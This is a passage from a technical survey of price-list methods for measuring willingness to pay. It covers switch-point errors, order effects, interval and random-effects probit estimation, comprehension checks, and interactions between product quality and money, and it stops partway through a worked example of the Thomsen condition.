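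A third option is to start at a random row. Holden, Tione and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation Bias in Multiple Price Lists*, compared this with working down from the top and up from the bottom. Their field experiment had 906 Malawian farmers each complete 20 lists about risk and time. With a random start, the first amount varies between people, so the researcher can estimate how strongly the starting row pulls the answers toward it.

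### Marking every row or giving one switch point

Asking for one switch point saves time and guarantees an answer that the researcher can interpret, but asking for a choice in every row shows how often people make mistakes. In South Africa, 46% of participants switched once and 24% switched several times. A third of those who switched several times switched exactly three times, which is what one slip in an otherwise consistent list would produce.

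How common inconsistent answers are depends on who the participants are. Jack and colleagues cite a review of 54 studies of risk, in which 17.1% of observations contained inconsistencies, and a mail survey of American energy customers, in which only 2.4% did. In Tanzania, Diekert and colleagues offered people who fish on Lake Victoria up to four net panels at each of seven rising prices, and nobody asked for more panels at a higher price. The participants had practiced with bottles of soda, they paid for the nets on the spot, and the list was short, so it is hard to say which of these features helped most.

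Forcing a single switch hides errors without removing them. A person who means to switch at $4.20 but types $4.90 looks just like someone who values the snack at $4.90. If people's values have a standard deviation of $1 and their errors have a standard deviation of 50 cents, the recorded values will have a standard deviation of about $1.12. The average will still be right if the errors cancel out, but the researcher will overestimate how much people's values differ.

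Some researchers instead present the rows in order and stop at the first switch. Besides the incentive problem of ending a list early, this turns random errors into bias. For example, a person might value the snack at $4.20 and make an independent error in each row, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. If the cash amounts rise, she has several chances to take the cash too early and can't correct herself afterward, so her recorded value will average about $4.09. If the amounts fall, she may take the snack too early, and her recorded value will average about $4.31.

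These biases work in the opposite direction to the order effect and can hide it. When Jack and colleagues kept only the first switch in their data, the estimates for the two orders were 1.8 and 3.7 rand, and the large gap between the orders seemed to disappear.

Narrowing down the value in steps has a related weakness, since one early mistake can send a person to the wrong part of the range. Preselecting answers is also risky. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that people asked for about $5 more for their data when the software preselected "no" in each row than when it preselected "yes". With no preselection, the amounts were in between. Software should complete a list for people only after they have indicated where they want to switch.

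Asking for one switch point is usually enough when the product is familiar and participants are used to such tasks. When errors are likely to be common, it is worth collecting a choice in every row, at least from part of the sample.

### Price lists and stated bids

Stating a maximum price should give the same value as marking a list of prices, but several experiments have found lower values on the list. Gao, Huang and Jung asked 340 students and then 1,215 online workers what they would pay for a film they liked. In both samples, people who used a list gave values that were lower by a little under half a standard deviation. The gap appeared for other products too, in two studies with 800 participants:

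| Product | Stated bid | Price list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of 12 chocolates | $20.69 | $12.42 | −40% |
| 30-minute massage | $59.70 | $40.42 | −32% |
| Two-hour cleaning service | $98.60 | $56.44 | −43% |
| $20 Amazon gift card | $17.77 | $15.42 | −13% |
| Vacuum cleaner | $78.74 | $55.58 | −29% |

Asioli and colleagues found no such gap for snack bars, although their study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for films. The gap may therefore depend on the product or the procedure. Gao and Jung, in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, also report lower values on lists than in open-ended answers across five studies with 2,941 people.

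The details of the table do not seem to cause the gap. Gao and colleagues tried steps of 5 cents, 25 cents, 50 cents and $1, put the money column on either side, and let some people click only on the two prices around their switch point. The gap remained in every version, but it shrank when they labeled the columns "Buy" and "Not Buy" instead of mentioning money. This suggests that a list reminds people of other uses for the money, whereas someone who types a bid may think mainly about the product.

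It is unclear which format is more accurate. The gift card is the best test in the table because its value should be about $20, and the bids came closer to that than the lists did. But bids have no upper limit, so a few very high ones can raise the average, while a list stops at its highest price.

Low values on a list can also hide real differences between products. In another experiment with 801 people, Gao and colleagues compared a digital and a physical format. The two formats differed by 0.39 standard deviations when people stated bids, but by only 0.10 when they used a list, which was not significant. If many people switch in the first few rows, the less attractive product has little room to score lower. A cluster of answers at the low end of the list is a sign of this problem, and smaller price steps there may help.

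Asking participants to type an amount after completing a list gives a more precise figure, but that figure still depends on the list. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's study, about 93% of participants typed amounts consistent with their choices in the list, and those amounts varied with the range of prices they had seen.

### From switch points to an average

The usual shortcut is to average the midpoints of people's intervals. This works well if the steps are small and everyone switches once, but badly if many people never switch, because their intervals have no natural end. Jack and colleagues tried it on their data, assuming that nobody valued the voucher at more than 100 rand above or below cash. The average was −18.0 rand with the lower ends of the intervals, 2.7 with the midpoints and 23.4 with the upper ends, so the result depended almost entirely on the arbitrary choice of which point to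 use.

A better method is to treat each answer as what it is, a statement that the value lies between two amounts. Suppose that values in the population follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a randomly chosen person has a value between a and b is

Φ((b − μ)/s) − Φ((a − μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For μ = $4.20, s = $1 and the interval from $4.00 to $4.50, this gives

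Φ(0.30) − Φ(−0.20) = 0.618 − 0.421 = 0.197

So about 20% of people should switch in this interval if those are the right values of μ and s. In interval regression, the researcher calculates the probability of each person's answer, multiplies these probabilities, and finds the μ and s that maximize the product. The mean can also depend on other variables, such as a person's age or the order of the rows.

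People who never switch can be included without making up an endpoint for their values. Someone who always takes the snack contributes 1 − Φ((8.00 − μ)/s) to the likelihood, and someone who always takes the cash contributes Φ((0.50 − μ)/s). But the estimates then depend heavily on the assumed distribution. With μ = $4.20 and s = $1, only about 7 people in 100,000 should take the snack in every row. If a handful of people in a sample of 100 do so, they will push both estimates up, whether they love the snack or have misread the list. It is sensible to report the results with and without these people and to try another distribution, such as one for logged values if a few people give very high answers.

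### People who switch back and forth

Interval regression has no natural way to use the answers of someone who switches more than once. Suppose a person takes the snack at $3.50, the cash at $4.00, the snack at $4.50 and the cash from $5.00 on. The common solution is to use the first and last switches, which puts her value between $3.50 and $5.00. This is reasonable but discards the two answers in the middle.

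Jack and colleagues propose a model of each row instead. Applied to the snack, it says that person i takes the snack rather than the sum m in row t if

μ + uᵢ + βxᵢ − mₜ > eᵢₜ

Here μ is the average value, uᵢ is the amount by which this person's value differs from it, and eᵢₜ is an error that varies from row to row. The variable xᵢ is 1 if her list began with the rows that favor the snack and −1 if it began with the others, so β measures the order effect in dollars. Both uᵢ and eᵢₜ follow normal distributions with mean zero. Economists call this a random-effects probit model.

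If her own value is vᵢ = μ + uᵢ and there is no order effect, the probability that she takes the snack in a given row is

Φ((vᵢ − mₜ)/σₑ)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors. With a value of $4.20 and σₑ = $0.50, she takes the snack 66% of the time at $4.00 and 27% of the time at $4.50. She therefore takes the cash at $4.00 and the snack at $4.50 in about 9% of cases (0.34 × 0.27), and the model treats this as an ordinary accident.

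The researcher cannot observe uᵢ, so the software averages over its possible values. For each value, it multiplies the row probabilities to get the probability of the whole list of answers, then averages these results, giving more weight to likelier values of uᵢ. It chooses the values of μ, β and the two standard deviations that best fit everyone's answers. Standard probit software reports coefficients in units of the error, so the researcher has to divide them by the coefficient on money to express them in dollars.

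In the South African data, this gave an average value of 3.6 rand for the voucher and an order effect of 5.8 rand in each direction. The standard deviation was about 42 rand for differences between people and 23 rand for errors. The errors are large enough that a person who liked a voucher as much as the same amount of cash would take a 100-rand voucher over 92 rand in cash only about 63% of the time.

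The table compares this model with common alternatives, all applied to the same data. The figures are average values in rand, grouped by which rows people saw first.

| Method | Voucher rows first | Cash rows first |
|---|---|---|
| Random-effects model | 8.9 | −2.4 |
| Interval regression, first and last switch | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| First switch only | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| People with several switches dropped | 8.7 | −3.9 |

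Dropping the 117 of 506 participants who switched several times made the interval-regression estimates more extreme. Jack and colleagues leave open whether this happened because the selection was biased or because the measurement became more precise. The people who never switched probably contributed, since keeping them raised their share of the sample from about 30% to almost 40%, and their choices depended heavily on the order. The remaining sample can still contain errors, because someone can switch only once but in the wrong place.

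The model assumes that a person's errors in different rows are unrelated, but someone who has just pressed "cash" five times may press it again out of habit, and such a persistent error looks like a preference. The model also requires some people to switch back and forth, because researchers use those answers to separate errors from real differences between people. If nobody does, Jack and colleagues recommend interval regression or a simple probit model.

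They also warn against using the results for individuals when errors are common. This is a problem for studies that build later choices on each person's switch point, as Im's follow-up does. Extreme answers need particular caution, since they are more likely to contain a large error in the same direction. If values have a standard deviation of $1 and errors one of 50 cents, the best guess for someone who switches at $7.00 in a population with an average of $4.20 is

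4.20 + (1/(1 + 0.25)) × (7.00 − 4.20) = $6.44

### When a list should agree with a direct choice

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that the share of people who take the snack can differ between a list and a single choice even if each person has the same stable preferences in both tasks and the errors average zero. So if a researcher checks a list against a single choice, as Freeman and colleagues advise, a difference in the shares doesn't necessarily mean that the list is biased.

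Suppose that people's values for the snack have a mean of $4.20 and a standard deviation of $1, and that errors have a standard deviation of 50 cents on the list and $1.50 in a single choice. When the alternative is $5.00, 24% of people take the snack on the list and 33% take it in the single choice. When the alternative is $3.40, 76% take it on the list and 67% in the single choice. In both cases, the larger errors in the single choice move the share closer to half. The two shares are equal only at $4.20, where both are 50%.

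This matters for the claim that lists understate demand. Gao and colleagues also found less demand on a list than when people accepted or refused one fixed price. Errors alone could produce this result if that price was above the average value and single choices were noisier than choices on a list. But errors that average zero do not change an average, so they could not explain the gaps in average values between lists and stated bids.

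If preferences are stable, and values and errors are both symmetrically distributed and independent of each other, the share of people who choose an option on a list and the share who choose it in a single choice must be on the same side of 50%. Freeman and colleagues' main comparison meets this condition, because most people in both groups took the certain $3, with a smaller majority on the list. Stable preferences can explain this only if the list was noisier than the single choice. In the data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyzed most closely, however, assuming stable preferences would imply that the single choice was noisier.

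They applied the test to 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations of lotteries, including valuations from price lists, and to 424 experiments from two recent studies. In the two sets, 45% and 23% of experiments failed the test, but only 20% and 12% failed by more than chance could explain. The test is lenient, since half of all possible pairs of shares pass it, so these results are less reassuring than they seem.

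The recent studies had collected both kinds of answer from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed normal distributions and estimated the average preference separately for single choices and valuations. They rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious in single choices in about half the groups and in valuations in the other half. The type of lottery also mattered, so one general correction could not fix the discrepancy.

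These data are about lotteries, but the argument about errors applies equally to snacks. The best way to check a price list against real purchases is to have the same people do both and to offer the direct choices at several prices. A comparison at a single price can show a gap even when the list is accurate, and it can miss a large difference in noise if that price is near the average value.

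## Explaining the task and checking that people understand it

People can give wrong answers even when lying can't earn them more, because errors cost them little money and many people misread the task. Researchers have tested this with cards and tokens worth a stated sum of money. Depending on the study, between 5% and 86% of participants gave the right value. The 86% comes from an experiment in Uganda in which interviewers explained the task in person and checked each participant's understanding.

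### How little an error costs

Suppose the computer draws a price evenly between 0 and R, and a person states a value that is d dollars away from her true one. The error matters only if the price falls between the two figures, which has a chance of d/R. She then loses somewhere between nothing and d, or d/2 on average. The expected cost is therefore

(d/R) × (d/2) = d²/(2R)

With prices up to $10, a $1 error costs a participant 5 cents on average, and a 50-cent error costs 1.25 cents. Im's experiment paid for only one row from 60 rounds, so a $1 error cost less than a tenth of a cent on average. Participants had to be wrong by about $3.46 to lose even one cent on average, and that is more than the average snack was worth on either list.

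Answering truthfully is still the dominant strategy, but someone who finds the task tedious loses almost nothing by typing a rough guess.

An experimenter can raise the cost of errors by drawing prices near people's likely switch points more often. If half of all draws fall evenly between $3 and $5, a person who values the snack at $4.20 and types $3.20 loses 12.5 cents on average instead of 5. Healy mentions this option but prefers equal chances, which are easier to explain. Uneven chances can also influence the answers. *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field* (Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Mazar and colleagues in which people stated higher values when high prices became more likely. Asking about fewer products is a safer way to raise the cost of errors, but even with ten rounds instead of 60, the $1 error costs only half a cent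 on average.

### When people don't know their own value

The same formula gives the reward for finding out what a product is worth. Suppose a person thinks a snack is equally likely to be worth $3 or $5 to her. If she cares only about her average payoff, her best answer is $4, and finding out the truth lets her avoid a $1 error, which is worth 5 cents. For a phone that might be worth $200 or $600, with prices up to $1,000, finding out is worth $20. That might justify half an hour of reading reviews, but if the experimenter carries out the choices of only one participant in 100, the reward falls to 20 cents.

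*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that uninformed answers need not be right even on average. In a version of the paper's example, half the population values a new product at $6 and half at nothing, so the average is $3. Trying the product properly takes more effort than it is worth to anyone, but people can take a free online quiz on whether it suits them. The quiz is equally likely to be accurate or to recommend the product to everybody, and nobody knows which.

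Someone who gets a recommendation has a two-thirds chance of being someone who values the product, so she states $4, while someone who doesn't get one states zero. The average answer is therefore $4 if the quiz recommends the product to everybody and $2 if the quiz is accurate. A researcher will never find the true average of $3, however many people take part, and would have done better to use people's initial beliefs instead of running the experiment.

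Camara and colleagues propose adding a bet before people value the product. Each person predicts the average value that the other participants will state and earns a bonus for accuracy. The bonus follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest prediction earns the most on average. People then state a maximum price or fill in a price list as usual.

Rewarding people for predicting others' answers can lead them to learn their own values. In the example, the average answer depends on whether the quiz is accurate, and a person can learn something about that by trying the product. If the quiz recommended it and she finds it worthless, the quiz isn't accurate. A large enough bonus makes trying the product worthwhile. As more people try it, the average moves toward $3 and there is less to predict. If only a fifth of people still rely on the quiz, the average is $3.20 or $2.80, and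 a larger bonus makes even that difference worth investigating. More generally, people keep learning until their errors are no longer related to one another. Such errors cancel out in a large sample.

The proof assumes the researcher can recruit any number of people and pay bonuses of any size. Even then, it guarantees the right average only if participants settle into a favorable pattern of behavior. Otherwise, it guarantees only an estimate no worse than the best guess from their initial beliefs. Camara and colleagues also prove that no method can give even this weaker guarantee for the number of people who would buy at a given price. If everyone states $3, they may all value the product at $3, or half may value it at $6 and nobody has checked. At $4, nobody would buy in the first case, but half would eventually buy in the second.

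The bet also adds a payment rule that participants have to understand, and it is designed to recover an average rather than each person's q. For most consumer goods, it is simpler to give people an easy way to learn about the product. For example, Asioli and colleagues let people taste all five snack bars before valuing them.

### Objects with a known value

Cason and Plott (2014) devised a test that separates misunderstanding from preferences. They gave people an object worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back, with the actual price drawn at random. Anyone who understood the task should have said $2, but only 16.7% did. Cason and Plott attributed many of the errors to "game form misconception", in which people think they are in a different game, such as an ordinary sale where the seller receives the price she asks.

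This challenged research on the endowment effect, because a seller who misreads the task this way will ask too much even if owning the object means nothing to her. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015) replied that a gap between buying and selling prices can arise without such misconceptions. But nobody seems to have shown that the original error rate was a fluke. When Bull and colleagues (2019) repeated the test, only 7.9% of people gave the right answer.

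In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) asked whether stated values at least rise with true ones. In a laboratory in Potsdam, 150 participants received a virtual object that they could keep for a fixed payment or sell at a random price between 0 and 100 units, each worth one euro cent. The instructions were short and contained no examples.

| | Object worth 30 | Object worth 60 |
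|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 75 |
| Average price asked | 54 | 73 |
| Gave a best answer (the object's worth or one unit more) | 5.3% | 13.3% |

Späth concludes that the method is suitable for comparing products, even with minimal instructions. The averages did show which object was worth more, but they differed by only 19 units when the true difference was 30. A researcher estimating how much more people would pay for a better product would have underestimated the difference by more than a third.

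Applying the cost formula to the averages and spreads that Späth reports shows that little money was at stake: mistakes cost people about 4 cents on average with the cheaper object and 2.4 cents with the other. But carelessness alone doesn't explain the results. People who typed numbers at random would have asked for 50 units on average, which is less than the better object was worth, but participants asked for 73. This is consistent with their expecting to receive the price they named. People who spent longer reading the instructions were also more likely to answer correctly, although they may just have been more careful in general.

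Burchardi and colleagues found far fewer errors among 200 people in rural Uganda, who bid for the 1,400-shilling card described in the previous section. About 86% bid optimally, and nobody bid more than the card was worth. The possible prices were 200 shillings apart, so a bid of 1,200 also counted as optimal. Each participant had first received a 100-shilling voucher and exchanged it for cash on the spot, which showed them how the card worked and that the interviewers would pay.

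The two results are hard to compare, because the Ugandans were buying instead of selling, could earn a larger share of a day's wage, and had an interviewer to help them. Späth's study does not show that most people cannot do the task, nor does the Ugandan one show that they will do it well from a page of written instructions. In the study by Drichoutis and colleagues, the online participants, who were selling cards, did about as badly as the laboratory groups.

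### Riskless "mirrors" of lotteries

In these tests, the object's worth was printed on it or stated in the instructions. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) used price lists for objects whose worth people had to calculate. One object was a set of 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. It paid either the contents of one random box (a "lottery") or the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for certain (a "mirror"). A mirror had no risk, so any answer other than its average was a mistake.

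In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with a few repeats. People typically overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and economists usually explain this by how people feel about risk or weight probabilities. Oprea found almost the same errors with mirrors. People overvalued a mirror with 10 full boxes and undervalued one with 90. By Oprea's measure, 82% of participants showed the typical pattern with mirrors, and 59% showed it at least as strongly with mirrors as with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also strayed further from the average with lotteries (a correlation of 0.68). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to the difficulty of valuing a complicated object.

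Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, blame a confusing design instead. They point out that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and these participants chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will value it as a lottery. Among the other 25%, the median error with mirrors was at or near zero. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that the comprehension questions covered how mirrors and lotteries paid, but not how to state a value.

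Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that this result depends on using the median. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average errors with mirrors were in the typical direction and highly significant, and people's errors with mirrors still predicted their answers about lotteries. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach, and that one early mistake is poor evidence of lasting confusion because error rates fell sharply as people received feedback. Simonsohn (2025) defends the use of medians in *"Complexity" 2*. Oprea accepts in *Reply to Data Colada* that the median can be suitable, but argues that it hides a strong imbalance here, since about three in four errors were in the typical direction.

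Both sides can be right about the numbers, because among people who passed every question, the typical answer was correct, but enough people erred in the same direction to shift the average. Researchers who use price lists often care most about the average, so it is not enough for the median participant to understand the task.

The dispute about attitudes to risk matters less for valuing a snack, because that requires no arithmetic. But whether Oprea's participants misread the payment rule or took a shortcut, they didn't work out what the object was worth, even though the price lists involved real payment. They had little reason to work it out, because only one in five received a bonus, and it depended on one of 28 lists. If a list runs from $0 to $25, a $5 error costs about a third of a cent on average under those rules.

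In another version, 100 participants stated a single value instead of filling in a list. This change in format affected the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### Explaining the task as plain choices

Many instructions describe the random price as a kind of auction, which invites people to bargain. Healy's script for the cheeseburger never mentions an auction. It goes through these steps:

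1. Show the questions as a list. Would you rather have the cheeseburger or $0.01? The cheeseburger or $0.02? And so on, up to $20.00.
2. Say that after the person has answered them all, you will pick one question at random, each with the same chance, and give her what she chose in it.
3. Point out that if she lies on a question and it comes up, she gets the option she likes less.
4. Say that you expect her to choose the cheeseburger in the first few questions and the money later on. To save time, she need only tell you the amount at which she would switch.
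5. Explain that you will fill in all the answers from that amount and still draw one question.
6. Remind her that a false switch point could leave her with something she likes less.
7. Ask for the switch point.

The order matters because by the time she names an amount, she already knows that it stands for a set of choices and is not a request for money. The online version, *Eliciting a Value*, addresses the same misconception with an example. Someone who values the burger at $5.00 but types $10.00 doesn't get $10.00. She has chosen the burger in every row, so if the $8.20 row comes up, she gets a burger when she would have preferred the cash. People can first try different amounts in a practice box.

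For a buy-or-keep list, each question becomes "Would you rather buy the snack for $4.00 or keep your money?" The example should show that a buyer pays the price in the row that comes up, even if she would have paid more.

Healy cites an experiment by Holt and Smith (2016) as evidence that lists help. Participants estimated probabilities, and their estimates were more accurate when they saw a list than when the instructions described a randomly drawn number, although the two procedures were equivalent. This supports the script, but estimating probabilities is different from valuing a product.

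### Which format people find easier

Participants in a study by Asioli and colleagues rated price lists as easier than stating a maximum price. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), the lists scored 5.95 for ease of understanding, compared with 5.59 for stating a price. The difference was larger for ease of deciding what to answer (4.93 compared with 4.22). Both differences were significant, but the groups took part on different days, and people who feel that they understand a task may still misunderstand it.

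In both groups, the first snack bar took much longer to value than the next three. People were probably still learning the task, which is a good reason to start with a practice product and discard the answer. Stated prices were also less precise than they looked. Two thirds of them ended in 0 or 5, more than three times the share expected if people had considered every whole number.

Burchardi and colleagues measured participants' performance instead of their opinions. They divided the 200 Ugandans into four groups of 50 and changed one feature at a time. For the price lists, an interviewer read out rising prices and stopped at the first "no".

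| How people answered | Where the price came from | Told that prices were equally likely | Optimal bids for the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a maximum price | A panel they chose on an 11-panel scratchcard | Yes | 78% |
| Price list | A panel they chose on an 11-panel scratchcard | Yes | 90% |
| Price list | A single panel, printed in advance | Yes | 82% |
| Price list | A single panel, printed in advance | No | 92% |

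The list seems to have an advantage of 12 percentage points in the first two rows, but this was not significant, and it disappeared when Burchardi and colleagues accounted for which interviewer each person had. Interviewers and villages together explained 47% of the variation in whether people bid optimally, while villages and design features explained 6%. In a field study, training the interviewers may therefore help more than choosing between these formats. Assigning interviewers evenly across the groups also prevents a weak interviewer from making one format look bad.

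The scratchcards were meant to build trust. If people suspect that a high bid will lead to a high price, they have a reason to bid low. When a card had 11 panels, people could scratch off the remaining panels afterward to check that it was fair. Interviewers wrote down each bid and photographed the card before anyone scratched it, so that the interviewers could not reveal the price early. A card with a single preprinted panel requires more trust, but it lets researchers balance prices across types of people, and it did no measurable harm.

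### Detecting misunderstanding

A clear script, worked examples and practice rounds reduce misunderstanding, but they don't show how much remains. Comprehension questions can both reduce and measure it if the researcher records people's first answers before correcting them. The first answers show how well the instructions worked, and the corrections help people understand the task. Oprea's questions had to serve both purposes, which is why the two sides could interpret the same mistakes very differently. A new question at the end, without feedback, would have shown how many people were still confused.

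The questions should cover how to answer as well as how the payment works. A good question uses the person's own answer, such as "You typed $4.20. If the $6.00 row comes up, what do you get?" Burchardi and colleagues asked similar questions about prices above and below each person's bid for the card, and 94% and 99% of people answered correctly on the first attempt.

However, people can answer comprehension questions correctly and still give a wrong value. In Uganda, interviewers asked people who had not bid exactly 1,400 shillings to calculate what they would gain or lose at various prices. All of them answered correctly, but only one changed their bid. The others either understood the rules but did not see what the rules implied for their own bids, or had another reason to bid low, such as wanting to keep their cash.

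A known-value item detects errors that comprehension questions miss, because it uses the same format as the real task. Späth suggests using one to pretest instructions or as a control question. On a product-or-money list, it could be a card that the experimenter will redeem for $3, and anyone who doesn't switch at about $3 has made a mistake. On a buy-or-keep list, a low answer is harder to interpret, since a loss-averse person who thinks of the price separately from the card might refuse to pay $2.50 for it. The Ugandan results suggest that few people think this way about a card worth cash. Varying the card's value between participants is also sensible, in case the number influences their answers about later products.

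Someone can get a perfect score on the card without having thought about what a snack is worth to her. Asking about the same snack twice, with a gap in between, reveals careless answers, but a person who misreads the task the same way both times will look consistent. People who refuse to pay once they know the price may also have misunderstood the task, or they may have run out of cash or changed their minds.

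Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who fail a check. Excluding everyone who made even one mistake would have removed three quarters of Oprea's participants, and those who remain may value products differently from those excluded. It is better to choose the exclusion rule before collecting the data, base it on a final question or a known-value item, and report the average value with and without the excluded participants.

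## When the value of quality depends on money or price

Someone can fully understand a price list and answer it carefully without having one fixed dollar value for a snack. The snack may be worth more to her when she also has more money, so two accurate lists can give different values. She may also take a high price as a sign that the snack is good. A buying list can then show twice the value she would put on the snack if she inferred nothing about its quality from its price.

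### One person, three numbers

Two attributes interact when the worth of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose a person's satisfaction with an outcome is

V = q + m + 0.05qm

where q is the snack's quality in dollars and m is all the money she has in mind. Without the last term, she would simply add up dollars. With it, each dollar she has makes the snack count for 5% more. For a snack with q = 4, her switch point depends on the list and on which money she counts:

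- **Product or money, with no other money in mind.** The snack gives her V = 4 and the cash gives her V = m, so she switches at $4.
- **Product or money, with $10 counted in both options.** The snack gives her 4 + 10 + 0.05 × 4 × 10 = 16. The cash gives her 10 + m, so she switches at $6.
- **Buy or keep, with an endowment of $10.** Buying at price p gives her 4 + (10 − p) + 0.2 × (10 − p), or 16 − 1.2p. Keeping the money gives her 10, so she switches at $5.

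The numbers differ because they measure different things, not because she made a mistake. The $5 is what she would pay for the snack out of $10. The $6 is the extra cash that would please her as much as the snack if she already had $10. A researcher who reports any of these figures as "the value of the snack" should say how much other money was involved.

The 5% is much too large for a real snack, because it implies that with $1,000 in mind, she would want $204 in cash instead of the snack. Interactions are more plausible when people use the product and the money together. A day pass to an amusement park is worth more to someone who can also afford lunch and the rides that cost extra. More money can also make a product worth less, as with a meal voucher, which matters most to someone with no cash for food.

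### Curved utility, removable interactions and lasting ones

A switch point that changes with a person's money is not proof of an interaction. The table adds two other formulas for the same $4 snack:

| Formula | Product or money, no other money | Product or money, $10 in both options | Buy or keep, $10 endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = √q + √m | $4.00 | $16.65 | $8.65 |
| V = q + m + 0.05qm | $4.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
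| V = q + m + 0.05q²m | $4.00 | $12.00 | $6.67 |

The square-root formula has no interaction, so the snack always adds 2 to V, however much money she has. But its dollar value changes the most, because an extra dollar means less to her when she already has $10. Economists call this change a wealth effect. Wealth effects are also a reason not to use switch points to compare enjoyment between people, because a richer person may have a higher switch point for a snack that she likes no more than a poorer person does.

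The second formula does contain an interaction, but a change of scale removes it. Multiplying V by 0.05 and adding 1 gives

1 + 0.05V = (1 + 0.05q) × (1 + 0.05m)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same person also ranks every outcome by

ln(1 + 0.05q) + ln(1 + 0.05m)

This formula has one term for quality, one for money and no interaction. Both formulas rank all outcomes in the same order, so they predict the same choices. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), make the general point that an additive formula and a multiplicative one are equivalent when only the order of the options matters. No price list can therefore show whether this woman has a removable interaction or a curved utility for money and quality.

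No change of scale turns the third formula into a sum. The extra money raises the value of better snacks by a larger proportion than that of worse ones. With no other money in mind, a snack with q = 4 is worth twice as much in cash as one with q = 2. With $10 in both options, they are worth $12 and $4, a ratio of three to one. Under the second formula, they would be worth $6 and $3, which is still two to one.

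Psychologists have the same problem with experimental data. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that some interactions appear or disappear depending on the scale the researcher chooses, and that scales with a lowest and a highest value can also cause trouble. A price list is such a scale. If it stops at $8 and the researcher records a $12 value as $8, the value of the better snack seems to rise less with the extra money than it really does.

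### What this means for Im's guarantees

Im's results assume that each attribute contributes its own term, so they exclude any interaction that a change of scale cannot remove. They do cover the removable interaction in this example, because its logarithmic form has the same function for quality and for money, as Im's model requires. That function always rises, which is enough for a product-or-money list to be accurate when she has no other money in mind. But it is curved, so it violates the linearity condition that the other two situations in the example depend on. The $5 and $6 are therefore errors of the kind that Im's theory predicts for someone with curved utility.

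The guarantees don't apply to the third formula. The product-or-money list still gives $4 if she has no other money in mind, but that number poorly predicts what she would choose if she already had $10.

Many experiments rely on an assumption of this kind, often without stating it. Agranov and colleagues state theirs and note that such assumptions are extremely common in economics. In their study of risk, the assumption implies that someone who prefers one chance of winning to another when the prize is small also prefers it when the prize is large. This requirement is weaker than Im's. All three people in the table would meet the equivalent requirement for snacks, because each prefers the better snack whenever both come with the same amount of money, although the strength of the third person's preference changes.

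### Why varying the endowment is not enough

Giving people different endowments can reveal errors in a buy-or-keep list, but it cannot prove an interaction. For a single product, some utility curve for money can explain any sensible pattern of answers.

The woman with the removable interaction would pay up to $5 for the snack when she has $10, up to $6 when she has $16, and up to $7.20 when she has $23.20. Buying at those prices leaves her with $5, $10 and $16. In each case, getting the snack exactly offsets giving up the money. A researcher can therefore assume that the snack is always worth one unit of utility, and draw a curve for the utility of money that rises by one unit from $5 to $10, from $10 to $16, and from $16 to $23.20. Other prices would change the widths of these steps, but the researcher could still draw the curve as long as starting with more money always leaves her with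 more after she buys at her highest price.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call such a series of equal steps a standard sequence and compare it to measuring a rod with copies of a shorter one. One snack provides only one such sequence. To test for an interaction that no curve can explain, the researcher needs a second snack and has to check whether the two sequences are consistent.

Varying the money still helps separate wealth effects and interactions from loss aversion. The researcher can offer the outcomes of the $4 row without a purchase by asking a person whether she would rather have "the snack and $6" or "$10". Someone who cares only about what she ends up with makes the same choice here as on the buying list, whatever her formula. If she takes the snack here but refuses to buy it for $4 out of $10, curved utility or an interaction between quality and final money cannot explain the difference.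 She must be reacting to the purchase itself or to how the question describes it.

An interaction like the one in the second formula is unlikely to explain most of the 35% gap in Im's snack experiment, where buying values were lower. If people combine the $10 with the price, the interaction raises buying values instead. If they ignore the $10, the formula treats the price as negative money, so the interaction lowers buying values, and the woman switches at $3.33 instead of $4. But to reduce an average of $2.87 to $1.87 this way, the 0.05 in the formula would have to be about 0.19. Differences between snacks would then be much smaller on the buying list, where switch points would rise by about 12 cents per dollar of shop price. In the experiment, they rose by about 29 cents on both lists.

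### The Thomsen condition

Additive conjoint measurement is the theory for checking whether two measuring sticks agree. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published another in 1964. They wanted to measure things that nobody can lay end to end like rods, so they used a step on one attribute to measure another, much as a price list uses money to measure quality.

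The central requirement for two attributes is the Thomsen condition. Write (a, y) for an outcome with money a and quality y, and ~ for "is exactly as good as". The condition is:

If (a, y) ~ (b, x) and (b, z) ~ (c, y), then (a, z) ~ (c, x).

To see why an additive formula must satisfy it, let f be the utility of money and g the utility of quality. The first two statements then say that

f(a) + g(y) = f(b) + g(x)

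f(b) + g(z) = f(c) + g(y)

Adding the equations and canceling f(b) and g(y) from both sides gives the third statement, f(a) + g(z) = f(c) + g(x). The argument works for any curves f and g, so curved utility for money cannot cause a violation.

Now let the three quality levels be x = 0 (no snack), y = 2 and z = 4, and start with a = 0. Under V = q + m + 0.05qm:

1. The lesser snack alone gives V = 2, so b = 2.
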